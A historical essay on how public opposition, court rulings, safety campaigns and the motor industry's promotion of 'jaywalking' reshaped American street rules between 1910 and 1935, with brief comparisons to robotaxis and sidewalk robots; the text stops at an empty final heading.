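# How Public Backlash Against Early Cars Shaped Street Rules, and What It Suggests About Robotaxis and Sidewalk Robots

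## City streets before the car took priority

Between about 1910 and 1935, people in American cities argued over whether fast motor vehicles belonged on shared streets. At the start, pedestrians could lawfully walk in or across almost any part of the roadway, and most people expected drivers to look out for them. By 1930 most city people accepted, willingly or not, that streets were mainly for motor traffic and that others could enter them only under set rules. Protest, lobbying, new traffic codes and many court cases contributed to this change. Cities now face a related dispute over sidewalk delivery robots and robotaxis, which carry paying passengers with no human driver inside.

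In both periods, backlash means organised or widespread public opposition to a technology already in use. It includes letters, petitions, votes, lawsuits and deliberate damage. Delivery robots and robotaxis are visible automation, meaning machines that work in shared public space, where people who did not choose them encounter them and bear some of their risk. Early cars fit this definition only in part because a person steered them, but pedestrians also encountered them without choosing them and bore some of the risk. Some results of the early fights over cars became durable norms, which are rules or shared expectations that outlive the dispute and the coalition that produced them. One example is teaching children to look both ways before crossing.

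### Who used the street around 1910

In 1910, walkers, pushcart sellers, horse-drawn carriages and wagons, and electric streetcars shared the roadway. The historian Peter Norton (2007), in *Street Rivals*, describes it as a public space open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct other users. In the 99% Invisible podcast episode *The Modern Moloch*, he compares it to a city park, where people rely on shared understandings and few written rules. Walkers preferred the sidewalk, which was drier and had less horse manure, but they stepped into the road wherever they liked, and parents sent children out to play in it. Little in the street moved faster than five or ten miles an hour.

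People used the streets casually enough to worry the first safety campaigners. In 1914, the Chamber of Commerce in Rome, New York, asked people not to "visit in the street" or do their nails on the streetcar tracks, but the request had limited success, according to Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, an extract from his book *Fighting Traffic*.

The old street was still dangerous. A bolting horse could send people running for cover, according to a University of Virginia article on Norton's research (2006), and streetcars killed many people. The best count is in the *Report of the Committee on Traffic Accident Statistics* (1930) from the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety, which the Commerce Department ran with motor, railway and insurance associations. The report attributes 2,124 deaths in 1920 to streetcars and 1,679 to vehicles that were neither motor-driven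 nor on rails.

### The rule of equal rights

Courts already had a rule for this mix of traffic, and they applied it to the car with little change. *The Law of Automobiles* (Huddy, 1909), a treatise for lawyers and motorists, quotes Delaware's Superior Court as saying that a public highway is open to the "common and equal use of the people on foot or in vehicles". Nobody had priority merely because of how they travelled. Everyone owed reasonable care, but greater danger required greater care, so the driver of a heavy, fast machine owed more than someone on foot.

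No general right-of-way rule settled in advance whether a walker or a driver had to yield. If the two collided, a court judged afterwards whether each had been careful enough.

In a 1916 case, Justice Kalisch of New Jersey's highest court wrote that a driver had "no superior legal right" in the street and that a pedestrian could rely on him to respect an equal one. The pedestrian in the case had started across Halsey Street in Newark, in line with the sidewalk of a side street. A parked wagon blocked his view for the first twelve feet of the roughly thirty-foot crossing. He looked north and saw only a team of horses approaching slowly, looked south, and took one more step before a car hit him. It had apparently swung out to pass the horses. The trial judge threw out his claim without letting the jury decide it, but the high court reversed that ruling 13–0. Kalisch added that electricity and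 steam had not changed the principles governing the street. Pedestrians had duties too, and the man would have lost if he had rashly stepped in front of the car.

The rule also protected motorists. If all travellers had equal rights, a city could not simply treat cars as trespassers, and Huddy reports an Illinois decision that Chicago had no power to make private motorists pass an examination and get a licence. Other courts allowed substantial restrictions. In 1905 California's Supreme Court upheld a Marin County ordinance that banned cars from the county's highways between sunset and sunrise, reasoning that country horses were not yet used to them. The judges thought the ban might become unreasonable once the horses were. Massachusetts's highest court accepted that the legislature could close particular roads to cars altogether.

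Norton writes of the walker's "inalienable right" to the street, and the city judges and officials he quotes often talked as though walkers came first. A New York traffic judge said in 1923 that driving was a privilege the state could withdraw. A 1926 survey for Chicago's Association of Commerce found nothing in the law to stop a walker from using any part of any roadway at any time. The appeal courts favoured walkers less. In 1927 the Ohio Court of Appeals declared that "ancient rights have not changed" just because new vehicles had arrived, but the same passage, citing an older railway case, gives neither walkers nor drivers priority. The law as written therefore treated the two equally, and the preference for walkers came from custom and the sympathies of individual judges.

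### Why the car did not fit

Equal use works tolerably well when everyone moves at similar speeds. In a Pennsylvania case included in the 1922 edition of *The Law of Automobiles*, the court said horses walked at about two miles an hour and trotted at six to ten, while cars traveled at anything from a few miles an hour to thirty or more. Legislators responded by limiting cars to the pace of a horse. Norton found that the median city speed limit in the 1906 state codes was ten miles per hour. Indiana's was eight, and had risen only to ten by 1919. Local authorities often set lower limits.

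People bought cars because cars could keep up higher speeds than horses and, unlike streetcars, could go anywhere. A motorist who kept to ten miles an hour gave up most of that advantage. Yet most city people in 1910, including many motorists, thought streets were no place for fast driving and held the fast driver alone responsible for any harm that followed. As Norton puts it, "Used as intended, the car was a misuser of streets." There were plenty of drunk and reckless drivers, but even an ordinary driver making normal use of a car was violating the law and his neighbours' idea of what a street was for.

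Such limits were also nearly impossible to enforce, and pedestrians' equal right to the street gave them little protection from drivers who did not slow down. Fearing for their safety, pedestrians began to keep out of the roadway well before any rule required it.

### Registrations and deaths

Cars were still rare when the argument began. The number of automobiles rose about fiftyfold between 1910 and 1930, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997). The table lists the official registration totals alongside motor-vehicle deaths from the 1930 committee report, except for the 1913 deaths figure, which comes from the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates*.

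| Year | Automobiles registered | All motor vehicles registered | Motor-vehicle deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 458,377 | 468,500 | – |
| 1913 | 1,190,393 | 1,258,060 | 4,200 |
| 1920 | 8,131,522 | 9,239,161 | 12,557 |
| 1925 | 17,481,001 | 20,068,543 | 21,926 |
| 1929 | 23,120,897 | 26,704,825 | 31,000 (preliminary) |
| 1930 | 23,034,753 | 26,749,853 | – |

Norton estimates that traffic deaths from 1920 to 1929 were probably well over 210,000, three or four times the toll of the previous ten years. Yearly figures from the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety support his estimate, totaling 209,881 deaths involving motor vehicles, or 244,560 with all other street and highway deaths included.

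About three in four people killed by cars in cities were pedestrians. The national share was lower, though the city figure is sometimes applied to the whole country. Pedestrians made up about 55 per cent of the 10,451 deaths in 1929 for which police departments and motor-vehicle bureaus sent in details. The University of Virginia article says that half of the pedestrians killed over the decade were under eighteen, while about 31 per cent of those in the 1929 returns were under fifteen. These figures do not directly contradict each other, because the age limits differ and children's share of car deaths was falling (from 29 per cent in 1922 to 20 per cent in 1928), but half looks high for the whole country. Even on the lower figures, cars killed between 4,000 and just over 5,000 children under fifteen every year from 1922 to 1928.

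Deaths per 100,000 registered vehicles fell from 136 in 1920 to 107 in 1926, so the death toll rose in those years because there were more vehicles. After 1926 the rate per vehicle rose again. People on the pavement faced growing danger throughout the decade, as the risk per head of population more than doubled. The danger was greatest in urban areas. In towns of 10,000 or more, the death rate from cars was 14.7 per 100,000 people in 1920, compared with 6.2 in the countryside.

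*Fatality Facts 2024*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports 39,254 deaths in motor-vehicle crashes in 2024, more than in 1929. But the death rate has fallen sharply, from 18.65 per hundred million miles driven in 1923 to 1.38 in 2023, according to National Safety Council estimates.

Early cars differed from robotaxis and sidewalk robots in ways that weaken the comparison. Cars were killing some 31,000 Americans a year by the end of the 1920s. Robotaxis and sidewalk robots have killed far fewer people, so mourning on that scale cannot explain the opposition to them. Car ownership also rose from roughly one car for every thirteen Americans in 1920 to one for every five in 1929, so many people who had resented cars as pedestrians later had their own to defend, whereas robotaxi passengers do not come to own the cars they hire. Finally, an early car had a driver whom a bystander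 could shout at and a court could fine, while people with a complaint about a driverless car must deal with a company.

### Three explanations of how cars won the street

Historians have explained the car's success in three main ways, and Norton sets out the two older ones before offering his own.

One explanation is consumer preference. Scott Bottles, in a study of Los Angeles, concluded that "the public decided" to make driving easier as an alternative to mass transit, and John Rae wrote of an American "love affair" with the motor vehicle. On this view, the streetcar lost to the car much as one product loses to a better one. The strongest evidence for it is the registration totals and the price of the Model T, Ford's mass-produced car, which Norton puts at about $300 by 1920, low enough for the workers who built it. Ford sold 15.5 million of them in nineteen years. But buying a car is different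 from deciding who may cross the road, which was already in dispute when most families had no car. In 1923 Cincinnati's voters did reject a plan to limit cars mechanically to twenty-five miles an hour, but they did so after an expensive campaign by the local car trade. 99% Invisible traces the popularity of the "love affair" phrase to a 1961 television programme from DuPont, which then owned about a third of General Motors. That origin is a reason to distrust the phrase, though not much reason to doubt that people liked cars.

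Clay McShane and Mark Foster put more weight on planners and other elites. McShane documented an early alliance of interest between car groups and city planners, who wanted to design a better city around the car. His leading example is Daniel Burnham's 1909 plan for Chicago. Once these elites had removed the streetcar rails and spread the population outwards, residents took the bus or bought a car, regardless of what they might have preferred. This account explains fairly well how cities were rebuilt with highways and parking lots, but it explains less about why the rules on walking in the street changed in the 1920s, when the streets themselves were mostly unchanged.

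Norton draws on a school of scholarship called the social construction of technology, which holds that rival groups settle between them what a technology is for. He argues that the main obstacle to the car was the common idea of what a street was, which had to change before engineers could rebuild anything. Car makers, dealers and motor clubs, who called themselves "motordom", worked to replace it with the idea that the roadway belonged to vehicles and that a pedestrian who strayed into it was a "jaywalker".

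Norton has some independent support. McShane found clashes between walkers and motorists in New York over who belonged in the street, and Peter Baldwin, studying Hartford, Connecticut, found that walkers gave up the roadway under pressure from new regulations and safety measures. But Norton goes further, saying that neither a democratic majority nor a free market produced the change. He also lists the sympathy of a growing minority of city motorists among motordom's assets, and that sympathy is a form of consumer demand. His focus on the 1920s can also make the earlier street look more settled than it was, since streetcars were already killing many people. Most likely, demand for cars created the pressure, the fight over rules and manners decided who gave way, and planners later built the result into the streets. That fight has the most bearing on robots, since machines are again filling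 sidewalks and streets faster than anyone can rebuild them.

Much of the American evidence for this account comes from Norton's research, which draws on letters to editors, trade-journal articles and speeches to safety congresses. The podcast and the university article both rely on his research too. Treatises, court opinions and official tables independent of his work confirm the equal-rights rule, the registration figures and the death counts. What ordinary people felt is harder to check, because people with grievances were more likely to write to newspapers, and advertisers may have influenced what newspapers printed. Norton acknowledges this, conceding that nobody can prove the car trade bought the opinions of the strongly pro-car *Los Angeles Times*, and that the paper may simply have reflected what its readers thought.

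## Street deaths, protest and the 1923 Cincinnati vote

Newspapers were slow to treat traffic deaths as a single problem. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, opened the first National Conference on Street and Highway Safety (1924) by recalling that two or three years earlier, accidents had hardly ever reached the front page. An accident that killed nobody and involved nobody important got, at best, a paragraph or two near the classified advertisements. Deaths got more space, though not always much. When a car killed two-year-old Joseph Mardento in front of his East Harlem home in November 1920, New York's *Daily News* ran an illustrated item on page eight. Goldman (2020) reproduces the item in *Toddler run over by car, killed*. By the end of 1924, Hoover said, more than two hundred big newspapers were working with national associations on a daily study of accidents in their own cities.

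Part of the change came from "safety weeks", local campaigns of parades, posters and street-corner warnings. The National Safety Council advised the organisers in several cities. Industries and insurers had founded the council in 1913 to reduce workplace injuries, which were costing employers more as states passed compensation laws. By the 1920s it had moved on to traffic. This background comes from Bunk's *When Cities Made Monuments to Traffic Deaths*, an extract from a 2022 article by Norton. Norton describes early safety weeks with parade floats carrying cars made up as death-dealing demons, and posters of mothers holding the limp bodies of their children.

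### Mourning in public

Some cities went further and put up monuments. On 12 June 1922 Baltimore's mayor, William Broening, unveiled a 25-foot obelisk in the courthouse plaza, made of wood and plaster and painted to look like white marble. Four plaster reliefs around the base showed vehicles killing children. A clergyman gave a blessing, and schoolchildren, Scouts, a church choir and the Women's Civic League took part. The organisers dedicated the obelisk to "the 130 Children Whose Lives Were Sacrificed by Accident" in 1921, according to History News Network's *When Cities Put Up Monuments to Traffic Deaths*, another extract from Norton's article.

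Norton takes all 130 to be victims of motorists, but that number looks too high. He gives a national rate of about 12 traffic deaths per 100,000 people. At that rate Baltimore, with about 730,000 people, would have lost fewer than ninety people of all ages. City rates were higher, but probably not by enough to make up the difference. The inscription doesn't mention cars, so the organisers may have counted children who died in other kinds of accident.

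New York held its own safety week that autumn. The Spectator (1922), a British weekly, reported a parade of 25,000 children and the dedication of a memorial in Central Park to the "martyred" young. Fifty "white-star" mothers, who had each lost a child to a car, walked in the parade. Their name recalled the gold-star mothers, who had lost sons in the First World War.

Norton argues that such ceremonies turned private losses into public issues, which is hard to dispute. He also argues that people in these campaigns saw a pedestrian's death as the city's failure to defend the right to walk, but the New York banners fit that reading badly. Organisers mourned the dead children as martyrs, but they also told living children to be more careful. Children carried slogans such as "A cat can risk eight lives—a boy can't risk one" and "A word to the wise, use your eyes".

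This mixture arose partly because people with an interest in cars helped run the campaigns. Local motor clubs joined in because they feared that more casualties would bring stricter rules on driving. Cincinnati's club marked the sites of fatal crashes as a warning to motorists. By 1924, a safety parade was no longer a reliable sign of hostility to cars. Minneapolis's two-week "Safety or Sorrow" campaign that year had a parade of a hundred floats, and officials lectured traffic violators in the mayor's reception room and made the last two hundred watch a film called "Play Safe". But streets.mn's *One Killed Here* (2018) recounts that the *Minneapolis Star* declared "the really fatal factors are the jay-walking and the illegal parking", and that the campaign planned penalties for pedestrians too.

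### Letters, courts and a coroner

People who wrote to newspapers often blamed drivers more directly. One reader of the *St. Louis Star* thought it "might be necessary to organize an antiautomobile league". Another wanted "the common people and the pedestrian" to organise, and a third wanted everyone to insist on their rights until the "auto-hogs" gave way, according to Norton. More influential people took a similar step in Chicago around the start of 1924, when representatives of leading clubs, welfare agencies, civic societies and law enforcement met at the Chicago Woman's Club and resolved to form a state-wide traffic commission, with legislation among its aims. Wilmette Life (1924), a suburban paper, reported the decision as part of a "war on speed".

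Many editors and judges also blamed drivers. In 1923 the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* said that a driver who hit a child darting into traffic and pleaded unavoidable accident was committing "the perjury of a murderer", according to a University of Virginia article on Norton's book. A Philadelphia newspaper wrote that judges generally told drivers that "they and their contraptions should be driven from the streets". One magistrate, convicting a truck driver of manslaughter, called him and others like him "a disgrace to humanity".

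Some judges also imposed stiffer penalties. In August 1923 Judge Delbert Wilmeth of Indianapolis announced he would send anyone convicted of speeding a second time to the Indiana State Farm for thirty days to six months. First offenders could avoid a fine by paying court costs and giving up their cars for five days to a year. The first man to give up his car had been driving thirty miles an hour above the limit, according to an *Indianapolis Times* report reprinted in the Weekly View.

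When the Chicago Motor Club blamed pedestrians for accidents, the city's coroner, Oscar Wolff, publicly replied that speeding cars caused them. In 1924 he joined the police chief, Morgan Collins, in a campaign to "save the children". The club called him "derelict in his duty".

But judges and coroners dealt with drivers one at a time, often only after someone had been hurt. Police could not watch every street, and motorists knew it. So some people wanted to take the choice of speed away from drivers.

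### The case for the speed governor

A speed governor prevents a car from exceeding a set speed. It appealed to people in the 1920s because it would work whether or not a policeman was nearby. One man wrote to the *St. Louis Star* that cars should be built to go no faster than fifteen or twenty miles per hour, and that people should "quit joking about speed limit laws". A robotaxi's operator can set its top speed in software, so protesters today have less reason to demand a separate device.

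Most police chiefs in a survey published by *American City*, a magazine about municipal affairs, in 1926 also liked the idea. Of those counted, 318 favoured requiring governors on cars in their cities and 161 opposed it. The question didn't specify a maximum speed, and the chiefs suggested speeds from twenty to fifty-five miles an hour, with an average of about thirty-five.

That average makes the result less radical than it first appears. City speed limits had often been ten miles an hour or lower, so a car with a governor set to thirty-five could still break many of them. Most of these chiefs probably wanted to stop the worst speeding without holding every car to the pace of a horse. They were also judging a general idea, with no campaign against it and no bill for fitting the devices. Cincinnati's voters had already voted on a much more specific proposal.

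### What Cincinnati proposed

Cincinnati had tried ordinary traffic rules first. In May 1917 the city limited cars to eight miles an hour in the business district and fifteen in residential areas. It also ordered pedestrians to keep to sidewalks and crosswalks, but did not paint lines to mark the crosswalks. Pedestrians resisted, and that August police arrested a woman for hitting an officer who had grabbed her arm as she crossed an intersection diagonally. By 21 May 1918 the city had recorded its twenty-fifth traffic death of the year, a twelve-year-old girl who was also the twelfth child killed by a car that year. These details come from Cincinnati Magazine's *Cincinnati Surrendered To The Automobile When Jaywalking Was Outlawed*, which draws on the city's newspapers.

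Motorists generally ignored the speed limits. In June 1922 an "Initiative Committee" announced that it would collect signatures to put an ordinance directly to the voters. The ordinance would require every car operating in the city to have a "mechanical speed regulating device" that shut off the engine at twenty-five miles an hour.

A second history in Cincinnati Magazine identifies the committee's members. Eli Frankenstein, a lawyer, was the chairman. The others were a railway employee, a railway auditor, the president of a rubber company and a letter carrier. None of them explained his motives publicly. The magazine speculates that the railwaymen resented losing passengers to cars and that the letter carrier resented the danger on his route. All the committee's money came from Walter Pentlarge, who ran a company that made bungs, the stoppers for barrels. In 1915, Pentlarge had hit a four-year-old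 boy who darted in front of his car. The boy was only slightly hurt, and the authorities ruled the child at fault.

By 1923 the petitions had 42,000 signatures, more than a tenth of the city's population. Supporters of the ordinance bought quarter-page advertisements, one of which read, "Your vote may mean your life."

The local car trade organised a "vote no" campaign, which won support from far outside the trade. The Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine, the Businessmen's Club and the Central Labor Council all opposed the ordinance. Realtors predicted that property values would collapse, and insurance executives predicted that premiums would soar. The manager of the city's Fall Festival expected out-of-town visitors to stop driving in.

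Opponents claimed in full-page advertisements that the ordinance "builds a wall around the city", because every visiting car would need a governor, and that it would make Cincinnati the "butt of national ridicule". They also argued that governors were useless downhill, where a driver could shift into neutral and coast as fast as the car would roll.

Cincinnati voted on 6 November 1923. The next day's *Enquirer* reported a defeat of seven to one, rounded up from 6.6 to one.

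| | For the ordinance | Against the ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | 1 | 2,200 |
| Money raised | $1,392.66 | $7,365.50 |
| Votes | 14,012 | 92,427 |
| Share of the vote | 13.2 per cent | 86.8 per cent |
| Money raised per vote won | 9.9 cents | 8.0 cents |

The measure received about one vote in favour for every three petition signatures. Even if everyone who voted for it had signed the petition, about 28,000 signers did not vote for it.

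### Why it lost so heavily

The opponents' full-page advertisements surely helped, but it is hard to believe that they alone produced a majority of 78,000. Norton calls the opposing campaign massive and well funded, and it raised more than five times as much as supporters did. Still, neither sum was very large. Judging by how the *Weekly View* converts a 1923 fine into modern money, opponents had about $130,000 in 2022 dollars and supporters about $25,000. The average gift to the opposition was a little over three dollars, which suggests fairly wide support, although some donors were large corporations. Car dealers may also have spent additional money of their own.

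Weak commitment among the signers explains the gap between the petition and the vote better than it explains the defeat. Signing takes a moment, and some people will sign to get a question on the ballot, or to be polite. Some of the 42,000 may not have been eligible to vote, or may have stayed at home. Others probably changed their minds once they had heard the objections. But the ordinance would have lost even if all of them had voted yes. If the 28,000 signers missing from the yes vote all voted no, switching their votes would have made the result 42,000 for and about 64,400 against, or 39 per cent support. If they all stayed at home, adding their yes votes would have brought support to only 31 per cent.

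The measure had defects. The downhill objection was valid, since a device that shuts off the engine cannot slow a coasting car and Cincinnati is hilly, but it was a poor reason to reject a device that would still work on level streets. Visitors were a more serious problem, because any driver from Kentucky, just across the river, would have had to fit a governor before entering the city. Unless owners could switch the device off at the city limits, Cincinnati's own motorists would also have been held to twenty-five miles an hour on country roads. That limit was ten miles an hour below the average that police chiefs later suggested to *American City*.

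The politician Alfred Allen also told voters that a court would find the ordinance unreasonable and therefore unenforceable. This was a campaign argument, but Ohio drivers had been challenging local speed rules with some success. In *Fremont (City) v. Keating* (Kinkade, 1916), the Ohio Court of Appeals considered whether state law prevented cities from regulating car speeds by ordinance, after a man was fined $25 for driving faster than fifteen miles an hour in the town of Fremont. In *Columbus (City) v. Geren* (Sayre, 1923), a lower court in Columbus later held that city's speed ordinance invalid because the state had already legislated on the subject. Judges might have treated a rule about equipment differently from a speed limit, but voters had grounds to expect a long court fight.

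The last explanation is that many voters already drove. Hoover estimated in 1924 that the country had 12 million cars in use and 110 million people, or about one car for every nine people. The average household had a little over four people, so fewer than half of households can have owned a car. If Cincinnati resembled the rest of the country, car owners could not have supplied 87 per cent of the vote unless most other people stayed away. That is somewhat possible, since only about 106,000 people voted in a city of roughly 400,000. Hoover also guessed that three-quarters of Americans used cars in some way, and people who rode in a relative's car or hoped to buy one also had reasons to vote no.

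Later evidence fits this explanation. In 1936, when far more people drove, respondents to a national *Herald Tribune* driving survey and a poll of Harvard students both rejected governors, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard and the Driving Survey*. Police chiefs, who dealt with speeding every day, had supported them ten years earlier.

A general mood of refusal cannot explain the result either. Ohioans voted on six statewide measures the same day and rejected four. But according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio 1923 ballot measures*, they approved one on workers' compensation with 53 per cent, and even a heavily defeated measure on property-tax assessment won 23 per cent. The governor ordinance won a far smaller share.

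The ordinance probably lost for a combination of these reasons. It would have burdened every motorist and visitor, and its flaws were easy to explain in an advertisement. Almost every organised group in the city, including its doctors and trade unionists, told people to vote against it. The result is therefore poor evidence that only 13 per cent of Cincinnati wanted slower cars, and the vote was not about whether pedestrians should give up the roadway.

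### Why the winners were frightened

The car trade had won easily, yet Norton writes that the referendum frightened motordom. It had good reason to worry, because five little-known men with a single donor had persuaded 42,000 people to sign the petition, and the initiative process had let them go to the voters without winning over the city council. If passed, the ordinance would have removed much of cars' advantage over older vehicles, and campaigners elsewhere could have copied it.

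Five days before the vote, the magazine *Motor Age* warned dealers who would not help to regulate traffic that "Some Day Traffic Will Regulate Your Bank Account". People kept calling for limits on cars' speed after the measure was defeated. One *St. Louis Star* reader asked for fifteen-mile-an-hour governors on 19 November, and the letter about gearing cars down appeared on the 24th, more than two weeks after the vote. Traffic deaths in Cincinnati also continued to rise, from 103 in 1923 to 157 in 1929 and 201 in 1934.

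Norton goes further and claims that no other experience did as much to convince the industry that it would have to fight for a secure place for cars in the city. The sequence of events gives him some support. About seven months after the vote, Hoover set up eight committees to prepare his safety conference, and men from motor clubs or the car industry chaired three of them. Roy Britton, president of the Automobile Club of Missouri, chaired the committee on traffic control. H. M. Crane chaired the one on the motor vehicle. A later report of the National Conference on Street and Highway Safety lists him as technical assistant to the president of General Motors. George Graham, vice president of the Chandler Motor Car Company, chaired the committee on public relations. He also headed a traffic planning and safety committee at the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, the car makers' trade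 association.

Some people in the industry had learned this lesson before the Cincinnati vote. In January 1920, Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned colleagues that bad publicity over casualties could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions" on cars. He proposed persuading city people that streets were made for vehicles. By September 1923, more than a month before the vote, his club was running newspaper notices titled "Who Is to Blame for Accidents?"

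National leaders had other reasons to act. Hoover's opening address emphasized the 22,600 people killed in street and highway accidents in 1923 and the public's demand for action. It did not mention Cincinnati. Norton's article supports its account of the vote with the *Motor Age* piece, the *Enquirer*'s report of the result and an advertisement from the day before. These sources show alarm during the campaign, but not what car makers concluded afterwards or that Cincinnati mattered more to them than the national death toll.

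It is easier to defend a more modest version of his claim, that the Cincinnati vote gave people like Hayes an example any dealer could understand, at a time when motor clubs were already trying to change the argument about safety. The vote also showed the trade that it could defeat a restriction without reducing the anger behind it. The industry's later press campaign addressed that anger more directly.

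## How blame moved from drivers to pedestrians

In the early 1920s, most city newspapers put all or nearly all of the blame for street accidents on motorists. By November 1924, Bruce Cobb, a magistrate in New York City's traffic court, complained that it had become the fashion to ascribe "from 70 to 90 per cent of all accidents to jaywalking", according to Norton. Motor clubs and car makers had worked for this change, using ridicule and accident statistics they compiled themselves. But they had a good deal to build on, since the word "jaywalker" was almost twenty years old by then, police officers had long used it, and several cities already punished people for crossing in the wrong place.

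### From bad sidewalk manners to dangerous crossing

A "jay" was a fool, especially a country person out of place in a city. People attached the word to almost anything. KCUR's *Kansas City invented the crime of 'jaywalking'* (2026) describes a "jay town" where nobody turned up to see a travelling Shakespeare company. Wilson (2009), in *"Jay walker" etc.*, lists a "jay rider" on a bicycle, probably from 1891, and thinks that whoever coined "jay walker" was copying "jay driver", a term for someone who drove a wagon or car on the wrong side of the road. Merriam-Webster's *Why Jaywalking is Called Jaywalking* quotes a Kansas newspaper complaining about such drivers in June 1905.

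Shapiro (2014), in *Antedating of "Jaywalker"*, found the earliest known use of "jay walker" in a letter to the *Kansas City Star* from that October, signed "B. H. B." The writer was pleased that drivers had mostly learned to keep to the right, and wanted people on the crowded downtown sidewalks to do the same so that they would not bump into each other and be called jay walkers. The letter does not mention crossing the street, and it is four years older than the first example in Norton's 2007 article.

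The word kept this meaning for some years. Popik's *Jaywalker (Jay Walker); Jaywalking (Jay Walking)* collects several examples, including a man who cut a corner in April 1906 and ran into somebody on the sidewalk, and a 1907 list of "town pests" in Salt Lake City that included people who walked on the left. In a 1911 *Kansas City Star* cartoon, jay walkers wander about and get distracted by a street salesman, while the few motorists are at the edge of the picture.

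Motorists were already using the term to blame pedestrians for accidents. In April 1909 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that chauffeurs insisted "with some bitterness" that their joy riding would hurt nobody if there were not so much jay walking. "Joy rider" was then a common insult for a reckless motorist, so the chauffeurs were responding with an insult of their own. By 1913 the *Washington Post* was describing jay walkers as men so used to cutting across fields that they zigzagged across city streets and got in the way of traffic.

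### Kansas City makes it an offence

Kansas City, Missouri, was the first city to seriously enforce a law against jaywalking. KCUR dates the ordinance to 1911 and says police made the first arrest, of Samuel Hebel, at 10th and Main on 25 January 1912. Newspapers were still describing the law as new that spring, so the ordinance's exact date is uncertain. Anyone who crossed a street away from the regular crossings risked a fine of $5 to $50. Boston and Minneapolis had older rules for pedestrians, but Norton told KCUR that nobody had really enforced them.

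The council apparently chose the insult on purpose. *Automobile Topics*, a trade magazine, reported in April 1912 that residents resented losing the freedom to cross where they liked, but also hated to be taken for "boobs, jays, ginks or farmers". So the council called the practice jay walking, and people supposedly began crossing in military fashion at once. *Jaywalkers, Jayhawkers, Jay-Towns and Jays* (2014), a history of the word based on old newspapers, reprints the report. The story suited the magazine's readers in the car trade and was probably exaggerated. In 1920 a Kansas City safety expert said that pedestrians, many of them women, had told policemen to stand aside, and that in one case women had hit officers with their parasols. The police relaxed enforcement.

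The law also drew mockery from outside the city. A writer in the *Albuquerque Evening Herald* proposed that pedestrians wear fenders front and back and carry a horn, so that freight trucks would have time to get out of their way. Other cities copied the law anyway. In 1913 the commissioners of the District of Columbia banned crossing between corners and declared that roadbeds "are primarily intended for vehicles". Seven years later, Charles Hayes of the Chicago Motor Club urged his colleagues to persuade city people of much the same thing.

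Police officers did a lot to spread the word "jaywalker". Traffic officers used it for anyone who ignored their signals. In 1915 New York's police commissioner, Arthur Woods, applied it to everyone who crossed in the middle of a block, and a *New York Times* editorial called it "a truly shocking name", while admitting that the habit might be rustic. When Cincinnati's pedestrian rules took effect in 1917, a police lieutenant told the *Post*, "The women are awful." The reporter counted 48 offenders on Race Street, 37 of them women. According to Cincinnati Magazine, the same newspaper had credited the low number of accidents on Fourth Street a year earlier to the "extreme care exercised by autoists". So at least one city newspaper was excusing drivers and counting jaywalkers well before the car makers organised a national press campaign.

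### Scouts, clowns and mock courts

Arresting people for something nearly everyone did caused resentment, and judges did not reliably convict. In 1921 an Illinois judge struck down a Joliet rule that made pedestrians use crosswalks or cross at right angles. Safety campaigners therefore tried embarrassment, which had already worked in factories. Industrial safety posters featured Otto Nobetter, a fictional worker who maimed himself every week through his own stupidity. Norton argues that the Nobetter posters returned to workers some of the responsibility that compensation laws had placed on their employers, and that ridiculing jaywalkers similarly shifted responsibility from motorists to pedestrians.

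Safety campaigns were shaming pedestrians in the street by 1913. In Syracuse that December, a man dressed as Santa Claus used a megaphone to denounce careless pedestrians as jay walkers. One safety reformer said the people Santa singled out "never forgot it". In San Francisco in 1920, campaigners pulled pedestrians into outdoor mock courtrooms and lectured them in front of a crowd. A year later, Boy Scouts in Providence, Rhode Island, summoned offenders to a "school for careless pedestrians".

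Safety campaigns began to use Scouts regularly to correct pedestrians. Norton suggests that Cleveland's safety week of 1919 may have been the first to do so, but KCUR quotes a Kansas City newspaper from May 1917 asking citizens not to get "peeved" if a little Scout turned them in the right direction. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, in 1921, Scouts handed out cards telling people they were jaywalking. The cards said that cutting corners had been "permissible when traffic was horse-drawn" but was now dangerous because conditions had changed. A local newspaper reported that thousands of people had learned a new word. New York distributed 600,000 cards in 1923.

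The cards avoided legal challenges, because a judge could throw out a fine but not a card handed out by a twelve-year-old. The wording also avoided an argument over whether people had a right to cross where they liked, by presenting it as a right they once had that was now out of date.

Clowns made the same point to larger audiences. At a New York safety parade in about 1924, a clown playing a jaywalker let a slow-moving Model T hit him repeatedly from behind while onlookers laughed. In Philadelphia in 1927, two "Country Cousins" dressed as yokels gave pedestrians buttons reading "Cautious Crossing Crosser". Unlike a fine, which punished one person, these spectacles showed everyone watching how they might look to others. Los Angeles relied on the same fear of looking foolish when it introduced its influential traffic ordinance in 1925.

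Schools used children to shame other children. In 1925, 1,300 Detroit pupils watched the trial of a twelve-year-old accused of jaywalking, and a student jury sentenced him to wash blackboards for a week. In 1930, a Texas pupil had to write an essay titled "Why I Should Not Jay Walk", in which he explained that jaywalking was against the rules. By then the American Automobile Association (AAA), the national federation of motor clubs, was the leading supplier of classroom safety lessons.

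The head of the Grand Rapids safety council admitted that the joke had left some people "very indignant". One Michigan couple collected about fifteen warning cards by crossing "in every place but the crosswalks".

In 1925, officials in Washington's traffic office disagreed over whether to shame pedestrians into obeying the rules. The new traffic director, M. O. Eldridge, a former AAA executive, wanted police to force stubborn pedestrians back to the curb so that bystanders' ridicule would reform them. When he went on vacation, his deputy, I. C. Moller, reversed the policy. "Our job is to protect persons using the streets, not humiliate them," Moller said. He worried that pedestrians would think the city was slowing them down to speed up cars. Eldridge later agreed to drop the word "jaywalker" from official use, but he also ordered arrests. Police soon picked up 83 pedestrians, 45 of whom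 appeared in court. The judge found all 45 guilty but released them once they had joined a "Careful Walkers' Club" that he invented on the spot.

By that time the word was already largely established without Eldridge's help. In 1924 a standard American dictionary had defined a jaywalker as "One who crosses a street without observing the traffic regulations for pedestrians", without marking the term as slang. Its editors assumed that such regulations existed, which was still disputed in many cities.

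### The figure of "almost 90%"

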